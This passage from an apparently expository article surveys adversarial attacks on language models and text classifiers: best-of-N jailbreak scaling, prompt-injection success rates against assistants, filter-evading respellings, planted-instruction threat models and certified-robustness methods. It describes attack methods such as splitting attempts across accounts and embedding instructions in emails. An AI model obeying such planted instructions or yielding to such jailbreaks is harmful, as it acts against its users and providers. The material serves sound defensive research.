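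Suppose p is 10% for half the requests and 0.1% for the rest. The average success of a single attempt is about 5%. If every request had that average chance, 99% would succeed within 100 attempts. In fact nearly all the easy ones succeed but only 10% of the hard ones, which makes 55% overall. After 1,000 attempts the figure is 82%. With enough requests whose p is close to zero, the average follows a power law,

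−log(average success) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the attack. On Llama 3 8B, success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to that model succeeded within the available attempts, so there were no extremely hard ones to slow the average down.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this variation to predict success at budgets too large to test. If a share A of requests succeeds within n attempts, their estimate for N attempts is

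1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α,

where α describes how quickly the remaining failures disappear. With A = 80% at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, for example, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 92%. On 159 harmful requests, predictions from 100 attempts missed the true rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to each request's observed success rate, missed by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

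The number of attempts can change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to letters succeeded less often at first than suffixes written by a trained model, but overtook them by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the letter changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%. In three other combinations of attack, model and judge, the attacks needed between 223 and 484 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests.

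Researchers disagree about how far such curves can be extended. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law. Earlier work reported a switch to faster, exponential growth at large numbers of attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* suggests that this may only reflect small datasets. That is plausible, because any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once an attacker has enough attempts to succeed on it, the remaining failures disappear quickly. A provider facing an endless variety of requests may not see the same curve.

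Prompt injections show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows what would have happened if every attempt had the same chance:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
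| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Newer models do better on newer tests, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that known injections collected by Gray Swan succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

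Those injections came from a fixed collection. Anthropic also reported results for an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Against Claude Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 tasks. If every attempt had been 9.26% likely to succeed, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every task, so the nine tasks where it never did must have been much harder to attack. With additional detectors for injected instructions switched on, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 tasks.

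An attack's success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### Limits on attempts, and cheaper computation

A real attacker may not get 200 attempts. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Rate limits and account bans could also restrict the number of attempts. At 20 prompts an hour, 484 attempts would take about a day from one account, but about an hour from 25 accounts. So a rate limit helps only if the provider can also recognise accounts that belong to the same person, and published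 success rates don't measure how often providers do this.

Someone who plants injections can instead spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, there is a 63% chance that at least one will obey. The chances are probably not independent, since identical assistants will often react to the same email in the same way. Either way, a limit on attempts per user would not hinder this attacker.

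A computation budget fixed in dollars loosens over time as computation gets cheaper. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the price per FLOP depends on the hardware or the contract. An attacker with M dollars who pays c dollars per operation can buy M/c operations, so halving the price doubles the number of operations. If computation became ten times cheaper, the gradient-based attack on the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about as much as rewriting by a language model does today. Under Feng and colleagues' formula with α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts would eliminate 60% of the remaining failures.

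This gives some support to the worry that expensive attacks create a false sense of security. A model that is safe only because attacks cost too much needs retesting whenever computation gets cheaper. Larger models can offset the effect, but in the Qwen2.5 experiments they did so mainly for the gradient-based attack. A limit of three edits, by contrast, allows the same set of texts no matter how fast computers become.

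Cheaper computation helps attackers get around a provider's limit on queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on a small open model and then used them against a larger one that stood in for a closed commercial model. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps. More searching on the small model hardly raised that figure, so the attack was limited by how well its prompts transferred to the larger model.

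## Which budgets describe real attackers

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defending classifiers against small perturbations and found that well over fifty used much the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier errs. The researchers then looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack under these rules, and found no convincing case in which the changed input had to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtle change might help an attacker escape detection for longer, but an attacker who failed with an invisible change could try a visible one or start from a different input.

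The papers often gave the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. They exempt some older research on spam filters from this criticism, since it limited how many features of a message the attacker could change but gave a realistic reason for the limit.

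Their cases suggest four questions about any attacker: who chooses the starting text, who reads the result, what must survive the change, and what resources an attempt requires. The reader may be on the attacker's side. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with obvious cropping that helps the stream evade a copyright filter. A security guard watching for disguises is an opponent and limits the attacker much more.

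### Someone evading content moderation

Someone who posts abuse writes the message themselves. If a filter rejects it, the rejected version becomes the starting text, because the poster wants to say the same thing in a form the filter will accept. Readers have to understand the insult, but the poster needn't hide the changes from them. A failed attempt does the poster little harm unless the website suspends accounts, and it reveals only that the filter rejected the message.

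Chen and colleagues based their crude visible changes partly on real users' posts and practitioners' experience. Five of their six rules alter a word by inserting a space, inserting a stray character, deleting a character, swapping two adjacent characters or substituting one character for another. The sixth adds distracting words at the beginning or end of the text. In one example, the poster splits a swear word with a space and adds "peace" three times at the end. This exceeds a budget of three character edits, although readers can easily ignore the extra words.

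Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected altered spellings on a much larger scale. Their system, ANTHRO, extracted over 600,000 of them from 18 million sentences that people had written, mostly online. It finds them by sound. Soundex, an older method for indexing surnames, keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also recognises look-alikes, such as a zero in place of an "o", and can keep more of the opening letters. For a word w, the permitted replacements are

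G(w) = { w′ : w′ occurs in the collection, code(w′) = code(w), lev(w, w′) ≤ d },

where lev is edit distance. "Republikan" qualifies as a replacement for "republican" with d = 1, while "dirrrty" for "dirty" requires d = 2. The attack experiments used d = 1, but set no limit on how many words could change. This budget therefore combines an edit count for each word with two further conditions: the new spelling must sound like the old one, and somebody must have used it.

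Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with three attacks whose rules researchers had devised themselves. They generated altered spellings of over 3,000 offensive words and checked how many appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. They also attacked two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. In the last column, software first removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected spelling. The success rates are averages over the two classifiers and three tasks:

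| Attack | Spellings found in real comments | Success on raw text | Success after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 80% | 74% |
| TextBugger (imitates typing errors) | 7.1% | 81% | 66% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alike characters) | 0.27% | 51% | 2% |
| VIPER (accented letters) | 0.13% | 54% | 11% |

ANTHRO has an advantage in the first column because it took many of its spellings from similar comments. Still, the low figures for the other attacks suggest that people rarely make most of the changes researchers invented. The two attacks with the least realistic spellings were also the easiest to stop with normalisation. Human judges thought ANTHRO's texts preserved the meaning better than TextBugger's and looked more like human writing. For example, they found "stuupid" more natural than "sutpid".

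The paper's headline success rates, 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, come from a version of the attack that could also use TextBugger's changes. All these results are for classifiers from 2022 and are a poor guide to current moderation systems.

The collection contains a range of spellings that people use and expect others to understand, which is close to what someone evading moderation needs. But not all of the 600,000 entries are attempts to evade a filter. People write "democRATs" to insult and "diiirty" for emphasis, and some of the spellings are probably mistakes.

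### Spammers and fraudsters

A spammer has to deliver an advertisement or a link, but can rewrite everything else. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of spam sent as a picture, which the spammer composes from scratch to get past the filter. There is no original message to compare it with, so a limit on edits doesn't apply.

In spam filtering, the order in which the attacker and defender move matters more than the size of a change. Any fixed method of writing spam produces recognisable messages, which a filter can learn to detect from examples. The spammer gains the advantage by studying the finished filter and adapting to it, and the defender can then adapt too. A test that gives the attacker one try against a fixed filter leaves out this repeated adaptation.

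An attack may still take many queries, even if sending each message is easy. On Amazon product reviews, Chen and colleagues needed an average of 219 queries per text with their crude method, which succeeded 38.7% of the time. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose substitute words, succeeded 43.0% of the time but needed 1,625 queries. A website would probably notice someone who submitted 1,625 versions of the same review.

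A fraudster's message must reach the victim and be believed. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, answer Chen and colleagues' case against imperceptibility by pointing to phishing emails and fake reviews. Standard security advice tells people to look for errors in emails, so a clumsy alteration that gets past the filter may still fail to convince the reader. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* likewise concludes from a survey of readers that existing attacks are impractical where people are involved.

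Tonni and colleagues treat suspicion as a matter of degree. One attack on a film review turned "graced" into "gaced", which a reader could blame on a typing error. Another turned "american teen comedies" into "usa childish comedies", which is harder to explain. They collected graded ratings of such texts, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions to make an attack produce less suspicious texts. If s(x′) is the predicted suspicion, the corresponding budget is

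{ x′ : s(x′) ≤ τ }.

This formula does not depend on an original text, so it can apply to an email that a fraudster writes from scratch. But it has the same weakness as similarity scores, because an attacker may find texts that the scoring model rates as trustworthy but people do not. The ratings are also of existing sentences altered by four attacks, and may not carry over to new emails.

### Someone seeking forbidden content

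A user who wants a chat model to provide forbidden information chooses every word of the prompt. No one else has to read it, and the user doesn't have to preserve any particular wording as long as the answer is useful. Rando and colleagues argue that no meaningful bound on the prompt exists in this case. Their argument depends on a difference between two kinds of safety property.

The robustness requirement for a classifier, f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x), depends on the input, because y is the correct label for x. Rando and colleagues call the safety property of a chat model independent of the input. If H is the set of harmful outputs, the requirement is

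f(p) is not in H, for every prompt p.

This requirement involves no original text. A researcher can still test a limited set of prompts, such as a harmful request with at most 20 added tokens, but the researcher chooses that limit for the experiment. An attacker can add 21 tokens, invent a role-play or write a very long prompt. Someone with a copy of the model can also retrain it or remove parts of it, which no limit on text covers.

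The independence isn't complete. Rando and colleagues mention a prompt that asks a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied. The output is harmful if judged alone, but the user learns nothing new. An attacker can also split a harmful request into harmless questions and combine the answers, so no single output belongs to H. And a model that refuses everything satisfies the second requirement. To rule that out, a test has to check that ordinary questions get proper answers, and what counts as a proper answer depends on the question.

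These complications make H hard to define, but they don't limit the prompt. The only limits left are on the attacker's effort, such as queries and computation.

### Someone planting text in a document

Someone who plants instructions in a web page or an email controls only part of what the assistant reads. The rest of the document may be the attacker's own or someone else's. The instructions have to work on the assistant, but they need to escape human notice only if someone reads the document. The attacker may never see the result of an attempt.

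If u stands for everything the attacker can't change and s for the planted text, the perturbation set is

B(u) = { u with s inserted at a permitted place }.

Sometimes the length of s has a real limit, for example when a website caps comments at 500 characters. Otherwise the researcher chooses the limit, as with jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues call this attacker unbounded too. They point out that the instruction can be embedded in innocent text or take effect gradually over several steps, which makes it hard to design a standard test problem.

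Still, this case differs from a jailbreak because the right action depends on the user's request u. Sending an email is harmless if the user asked for it, but a breach if the instruction came only from the planted text. The assistant should do what it would properly have done without that instruction. As in classification, there is therefore a correct behaviour that the attack should not change, although the planted text may also contain information that should change the answer. For example, an assistant summarising a page should include the opinion in a new comment without obeying the comment's commands.

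### How much expertise real attackers use

Many published attacks use gradients or thousands of queries. There is little evidence that criminals do the same, at least in the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, where classifiers look for hostile traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a joint project in which academic and industry researchers could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point. It adds that outsiders can't see these detectors' gradients or send them test queries, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are a more practical attack.

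Published lists of real attacks can also be misleading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases described as real, mainly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. For text, Chen and colleagues cite 2019 research in which people who posted illicit ads online used only simple tricks.

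This evidence is limited because successful attackers seldom publish their methods, and network traffic is harder to manipulate freely than text. Anyone can also download an open language model, compute gradients on it and try the resulting prompts on other models. Defenders therefore have good reason to test against attackers who know everything about the system. But the success rate of such an attack measures what a capable opponent could do, which may be very different from what an ordinary spammer does.

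### The budget that fits each attacker

| Attacker | Starting text | What must survive | What limits attempts | Budget that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person evading moderation | Their own rejected post | A message that readers understand | Account suspensions | Any legible rewording or respelling, with few queries and only yes-or-no answers |
| Spammer | None | The link or offer | Blocked accounts and updated filters | Any text that contains the link or offer |
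| Fraudster | None, or an earlier message | The link or request, and the victim's trust | The same | A limit on how suspicious the text looks |
| Person planting instructions | A document, their own or someone else's | An instruction that works on the assistant | Little or no view of the result | Insertions only, in the part they control |
| User seeking forbidden content | None | A useful answer | Time, money and account bans | A limit on queries or computation, and none on the text |

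None of these attackers is limited to a fixed number of edits. The closest constraint is that each word must stay legible, which may limit changes within a word but not across a whole message. A requirement that the text keep its meaning fits only the first attacker reasonably well, and even that attacker may add unrelated words.

A user who makes typing errors isn't an adversary, because nobody designed the errors to fool the model, so researchers should measure average accuracy on typing errors rather than the worst case. Suppose that exactly one of the 18,995 single-edit versions of a 100-character text fools a classifier. An attacker who can search will find that version, so the text counts as a failure under a one-edit budget. A user who makes one error uniformly at random has less than a 0.01% chance of producing it. Real typing errors aren't uniformly random, so the test should use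 errors that people actually make.

### Whether research needs a realistic budget

An unrealistic budget may still be useful for research. Rando and colleagues note that resistance to small pixel changes was necessary, but not sufficient, for an image classifier to be robust. The same holds for text. An attacker who can submit anything can submit texts within three edits of the original, so a model that fails on those texts also fails against that attacker. A model that passes the three-edit test may still fail on other texts.

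*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* independently reached a similar diagnosis to the paper by Rando and colleagues at about the same time. It gives two reasons for limiting an attacker. A limit can describe a practical restriction, or it can make an experiment informative, since an attacker without limits usually wins. A limit set for the second reason doesn't have to be realistic.

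Most of the paper's proposals simplify the attacker's goal instead of the input. For instance, researchers could test whether a model can be made to use slurs, because software can detect slurs more reliably than a language model can judge harm. They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only after a hidden trigger phrase. A successful prompt is then known to exist, so an attack that doesn't find one has failed. With an ordinary chat model, nobody can tell whether a search failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

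The paper concedes that such tests may widen the gap between research and real threats. Real services combine models with input filters, output filters and user monitoring, and an attacker has to get past all of them. People also find attacks that nobody had thought to include in a formal test. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, and automated attacks had not revealed this. Similarly, some image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed when the colours changed.

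The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rando and colleagues consider the view that the field is right to tackle real attackers directly, but conclude that well-defined sub-problems are better for scientific understanding. They accept loosely defined attacks for demonstrating a clear and immediate danger, and want each paper to state which purpose it serves. Gilmer and colleagues likewise aim their criticism at papers that claim to improve security. How much a defence built for an artificial budget helps against a realistic one is still an open question, which experiments can test.

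### Whether training for one budget helps with another

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text. Some rank search results by relevance, and others, called reward models, rate a chatbot's answers during its training. Failure is easy to define for these models. An irrelevant passage should not rank first, and adding an unrelated sentence to a good passage should not raise its score. This is a good example of a simpler objective because it doesn't require a judge of harm. The attacks are also realistic, because people have reasons to push advertising or false information up the search results.

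The researchers trained each model against different attacks and then tested it against all of them. One attack swapped tokens with the help of gradients, for up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts per step. Another inserted an unrelated sentence. For swaps, the table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, counting failures as 512, so higher is better. For insertions, it gives the success rate, so lower is better:

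| Training | Ranking model: swaps | Ranking model: insertions | Reward model: swaps | Reward model: insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 62 steps | 21.1% | 94 steps | 2.33% |
| Against token swaps | 178 steps | 21.8% | 258 steps | 2.04% |
| Against insertions | 52 steps | 0.20% | 142 steps | 0.03% |
| Against several attacks combined | 151 steps | 0.32% | 272 steps | 0.03% |

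Training against swaps nearly tripled the steps a swap attack needed but did almost nothing to stop inserted sentences. Training against small changes to the model's internal numbers, a common substitute for attacks on the text, didn't help the ranking model much against insertions either, which succeeded 20.1% of the time. Training against insertions made the reward model more resistant to swaps but the ranking model slightly less resistant.

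The combined training came close to the best specialised training in every column, and it didn't make the ranking model less useful on ordinary searches. So a developer who is unsure which attacker to expect can train against several. Protection against swaps was still weak, though. Given all 512 steps, swap attacks succeeded against the ranking model 94.5% of the time after combined training, compared with 97.9% before.

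Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked the question more directly. Realistic attacks can be slow to run. Theirs took between about 4 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones, so training on cheap unrealistic examples would be convenient. For text, they trained classifiers on character substitutions, which they considered unrealistic, and tested them against two attacks that swap words for synonyms. These are the accuracies under attack by TextFooler:

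| Training | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| On character substitutions | 9.3% | 19.2% | 17.3% |
| On TextFooler's word swaps | 17.7% | 43.2% | 26.1% |

Training on character substitutions gave only 12% to 31% of the improvement that training on word swaps gave, and 36% to 56% against PWWS, the other synonym attack. Training four times as long brought no lasting gain. In detecting traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, training on unrealistic examples worked perfectly, raising accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100% on one dataset. In detecting malware, it brought little or no benefit.

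To look for an explanation, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how each attack shifts the model's internal representation of an input. For malware, the two kinds of attack shifted it in different directions. For text, they shifted it in nearly the same direction and about equally far, much as they did for botnets, yet the protection was only partial. The researchers attribute this to the word swaps reaching many regions that the character substitutions never did. Similar direction alone is therefore a poor guide to whether training against one attack will protect against another.

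Their labels are also questionable. They called character substitutions unrealistic because a proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. But the spellings that Le and colleagues collected show that people alter characters, and many of TextFooler's swaps change the meaning. For someone evading moderation, misspellings may well be the more realistic attack. The experiment is stronger evidence that robustness in one unit carries over poorly to another than that training on realistic attacks beats training on unrealistic ones.

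A defence fitted to realistic changes can also fail against other changes. Le and colleagues built a classifier that uses only the sound codes of words, which most human respellings leave unchanged. On toxic comments, ANTHRO's human respellings succeeded 14% of the time against this classifier and 72% against ordinary BERT. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's artificial misspellings, which often change a word's sound, the rates were 86% and 82%. Training BERT on human respellings from a separate set of comments gave success rates of 41% for ANTHRO alone and 72% for the combined attack. This protected less well than the sound-based classifier against ANTHRO alone, but better against the combined attack.

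## How certificates for text classifiers work

Within its budget, a certificate rules out surprises like the one that defeated Le and colleagues' sound-based classifier. Researchers have three main ways to cover every text in the perturbation set B(x) without running the classifier on each one:

- *Bound propagation* tracks the range of values that every number inside the network could take.
- *Lipschitz bounds* limit how far one edit can move the classifier's scores.
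- *Randomized smoothing* takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text, and limits how many votes an attacker can change.

### Bound propagation over synonym lists

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector. It then computes new numbers from these, layer by layer, until it has a score for each label. If an attacker may swap words for listed synonyms, all these numbers can vary. Bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value each could reach.

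Jia and colleagues begin by drawing a box around the vectors of the permitted words. If φ(w) is the vector of the word w, the limits for its j-th number at position i of the text are

lower = min φ(w)ⱼ and upper = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, and "good" is (2, 1), "fine" is (1, 0) and "great" is (3, 2). If the attacker can choose any of these words, the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2.

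Most layers compute weighted sums. To get the highest possible sum, one multiplies the positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and the negative weights by the lower limits. Swapping the limits gives the lowest possible sum. For example, if one number lies between 1 and 3 and another between 0 and 2, subtracting the second from the first gives a result between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 3. Jia and colleagues worked out similar rules for multiplication and other operations common in language models. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of the allowed synonyms can change the answer.

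The toy example also shows why the method can fail. The difference is exactly 1 for all three words, yet the calculated range runs from −1 to 3. The box includes the corner (1, 2), although no permitted word has that vector. Later layers can widen the range further, until it is too wide to prove anything. This helps explain why the method certified almost nothing for the ordinarily trained network.

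Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the ranges narrow. During training they minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest possible loss,

where the loss measures how wrong the network is, the highest possible loss comes from the propagated bounds, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. They started with small boxes and widened them gradually. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. The network also learned to rearrange the word vectors before the boxes were drawn, so that synonyms fitted into smaller boxes. Without this step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%, which is hardly better than calling every review positive. With it, the best network reached the 74.2% reported earlier.

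The method suits some networks better than others. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, so its numbers go through a long chain of steps, and the ranges can widen at each one. After the same kind of training, the LSTM's certified accuracy was 63.0%.

Training for certification took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. When the attack succeeded against a network trained for certification, it changed only a couple of words, whereas against ordinary networks it sometimes succeeded only after many changes.

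### Bound propagation with a limit on substitutions

Boxes suit a budget that lets every word change but work badly for one such as "at most three typing errors", because a box that lets any character change also contains texts in which all of them have changed. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter shape.

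Let x₀ be the list of numbers that represents the original text, and let p₁, p₂ and so on represent all the texts with one substitution. For a budget of δ substitutions, the corners of the shape are x₀ and

x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀), for every m.

Each of these corners is x₀ plus the change from a single substitution, multiplied by δ. When δ = 3, the average of three such corners is x₀ plus the three changes at their normal size. If the substitutions are at different positions, this average is exactly the text with all three substitutions. Texts with fewer substitutions also lie inside the shape, because x₀ is one of its corners. The shape therefore contains every permitted text, although building it requires only the single-substitution versions.

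The method runs the network's first layer at each corner of the region enclosing the altered sentences, records the lowest and highest results, and carries those intervals through the remaining layers. One test sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 versions with up to three errors, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. A larger budget would add many more versions without adding corners.

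Boxes need a fixed number of positions, so the method in this form can't handle insertions or deletions. A later adaptation handles them by running the classifier's first layers on every text one edit away. There can be 85,686 such texts for a news item, and the calculation took about as long as testing the whole classifier on each one. The adaptation also worked only for a budget of one edit.

### Lipschitz bounds

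Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this enumeration with a method called LipsLev. Let g(x) be the margin, the score of the predicted label minus the score of its closest rival. Suppose that one character edit can never change the margin between any two labels by more than G, which is called a Lipschitz constant. Then k edits can change it by at most k × G, and the certified radius is at least

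g(x) / G, rounded down.

For example, with a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, so the answer stays the same, but three edits might change it.

G is the product of one factor for each layer. The first layer turns characters into vectors, and its factor is the largest change a single edit can cause. This is the length of the longest character vector for an insertion or deletion, and the greatest distance between two character vectors for a substitution. The next layer slides a window along the text. Each character appears in several windows, so this layer's factor adds up the character's possible effect in all of them. The last factor depends on how differently the network weights its evidence for the two labels.

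After the first layer, the text is a sequence of vectors, so ordinary edit distance no longer applies. LipsLev uses a version that weights each change by its size. Removing a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

Multiplying worst cases can make G very large. In networks trained the ordinary way on film-review sentences, G ranged from about 129 to 2,850, and the method certified none of their answers. Penalising a large G during training gave either accurate networks with almost no certificates or networks little better than always giving the same answer. LipsLev instead divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps G at 1 or below. This lowered accuracy on the film-review sentences from 86–89% to 63–67%.

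The researchers also tested LipsLev on AG-News, a collection of news items with four topic labels. The most accurate version got 74.80% of the unaltered items right. These are its results when an attacker may edit characters:

| Edit distance | Certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack by Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.80% | 62.07% | 62.20% |
| 2 | 13.93% | Too slow to compute | 46.47% |

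Testing every permitted text at distance 1 showed that the network was robust on 62.07% of the items, but the certificate confirmed this for only 38.80%. The attack's estimate was much closer to the true figure, at 62.20%. At distance 2, robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 13.93% and 46.47%. The certificate's main advantage is speed. It took about a hundredth of a second per item, compared with 29 seconds for testing every text one edit away.

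The gap was smaller on a fake-news dataset. One network had 75.33% certified accuracy at distance 2 and 79.33% accuracy under attack, though this test used only 50 articles. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because each character matters less.

All these networks have a single convolutional layer and take individual characters as input. The method is difficult to extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because standard transformers have no finite G and one character edit can change how the tokenizer splits the text.

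### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it also works with transformers. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Two similar texts can produce many of the same altered copies, so their votes can't differ much. The certificate applies to the vote, not the underlying classifier, which may still be easy to fool.

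Methods differ in how they alter the copies. SAFER swaps words for random synonyms from fixed lists, so its guarantee covers only attackers who use those lists. RanMASK (2023) replaces random words with a mask symbol, and its guarantee covers word substitutions whichever substitutes the attacker chooses. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes random words, and its guarantee covers substitutions, insertions and deletions.

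### Deriving the masking bound

Suppose a text has n tokens, and each copy keeps k of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. An attacker changes r tokens. If all the changed tokens happen to be masked, the copy is identical to a copy of the original text. This happens when the k visible tokens all come from the n − r unchanged ones, so its probability is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed token used to vote for the correct label and now votes against it. These copies make up a share 1 − q of the total, so

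share after the attack ≥ share before − (1 − q) = share before − 1 + q.

If the result is above one half, the label keeps its majority.

Take a text of 50 tokens of which each copy shows 5, and suppose the label gets 90% of the votes. With four changed tokens,

q = C(46, 5) / C(50, 5) = 0.647,

and the label keeps at least 0.90 − 1 + 0.647 = 0.547 of the votes. With five changed tokens, q falls to 0.577 and the guaranteed share to 0.477. The certified radius is therefore 4. An attack with five changes may not exist, but this bound can't exclude it.

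Masking more tokens strengthens the certificate only if the classifier can still recognise the label. If each copy showed 10 tokens instead of 5, a 90% share would certify only two changes. But showing fewer tokens gives the classifier less information, so the share may fall. With 5 of 50 tokens visible, even a unanimous vote certifies at most six changes, because q is below one half for seven.

### Deriving the deletion bound

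CERT-ED deletes each word with the same probability d, independently of the others, and closes the gaps. If an attacker substitutes r words, a copy of the altered text loses all of them with probability d^r. Only original words then remain, and a copy of the original text that loses the words at those positions is distributed in exactly the same way. As with masking, the worst case is that all the other copies change sides, so

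share after r substitutions ≥ share before − 1 + d^r.

If a label gets 95% of the votes at a deletion rate of 0.9, it keeps at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.9^5 = 0.540 of the votes after five substitutions. After six, the guaranteed share falls below half, to 0.481, so the certified radius is 5.

When there are more than two labels, a label can win with less than half the votes. If p₁ is the winner's share and p₂ the runner-up's, the winner's share can fall by at most 1 − d^r and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. The winner therefore stays ahead if

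d^r > 1 − (p₁ − p₂) / 2.

If the top two classes receive 60% and 20% of the votes and the deletion rate is 0.9, comparing their shares certifies the prediction against two substitutions. Requiring the winner to keep more than half the votes would certify none.

### Why deleting words covers insertions

If the attacker inserts r words, a copy loses all of them with probability d^r. What remains is a random copy of the original text, so in those cases the label gets its original share of the votes. Therefore

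share after r insertions ≥ d^r × share before.

With the same numbers as before, the label keeps at least 0.9^6 × 0.95 = 0.505 of the votes after six insertions. Masking can't provide this guarantee because a masked copy has as many positions as the text it came from, so no copy of a 51-word text can equal a copy of a 50-word text.

The same reasoning works in reverse when the attacker deletes words. Some copies of the original text lose those r words by chance, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the shortened text. This gives

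share after r deletions ≥ (share before − 1 + d^r) / d^r,

which stays above one half for up to 21 deletions in this example. Each copy already loses 90% of its words, so a few more missing words make little difference. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case for any mixture of edits. The five edits certified for substitutions can therefore be of any kind.

They also show that another certificate, Text-CRS (2024), can't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in texts longer than two words. Text-CRS measures how far words move from their original positions. If an attacker deletes the first of 50 words, the other 49 each move one place, and the blank moves 49 places to the end. The total is 98 places, but Text-CRS can certify at most 50 for a text of this length.

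### The sampling step

A text of 38 words has 2^38, or about 275 billion, possible patterns of deletion. That is too many to classify, so the defender estimates the vote from a random sample. The sample may overstate the winning label's share of the vote, so the certificate has to use a cautious lower estimate of that share, called a Clopper–Pearson bound.

If the label's true share were only one half, five copies would all vote for it with probability (1/2)^5, or 3.1%. At a two-sided significance level of 5%, the threshold is 2.5%, so five unanimous votes are too few to establish a majority. Six copies would all vote for it with probability 1.6%, so at least six are needed.

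Certifying edits takes more copies, because the label needs a larger share of the votes. These are the numbers for a deletion rate of 0.9, if every copy gives the same answer:

| What the vote has to prove | Share required | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| The label has a majority | Above 50% | 6 |
| It survives one substitution | Above 60% | 8 |
| It survives five substitutions | Above 91.0% | 39 |
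| It survives six substitutions | Above 96.9% | 116 |

No number of copies can certify seven substitutions at this rate, because the required share would exceed 100%.

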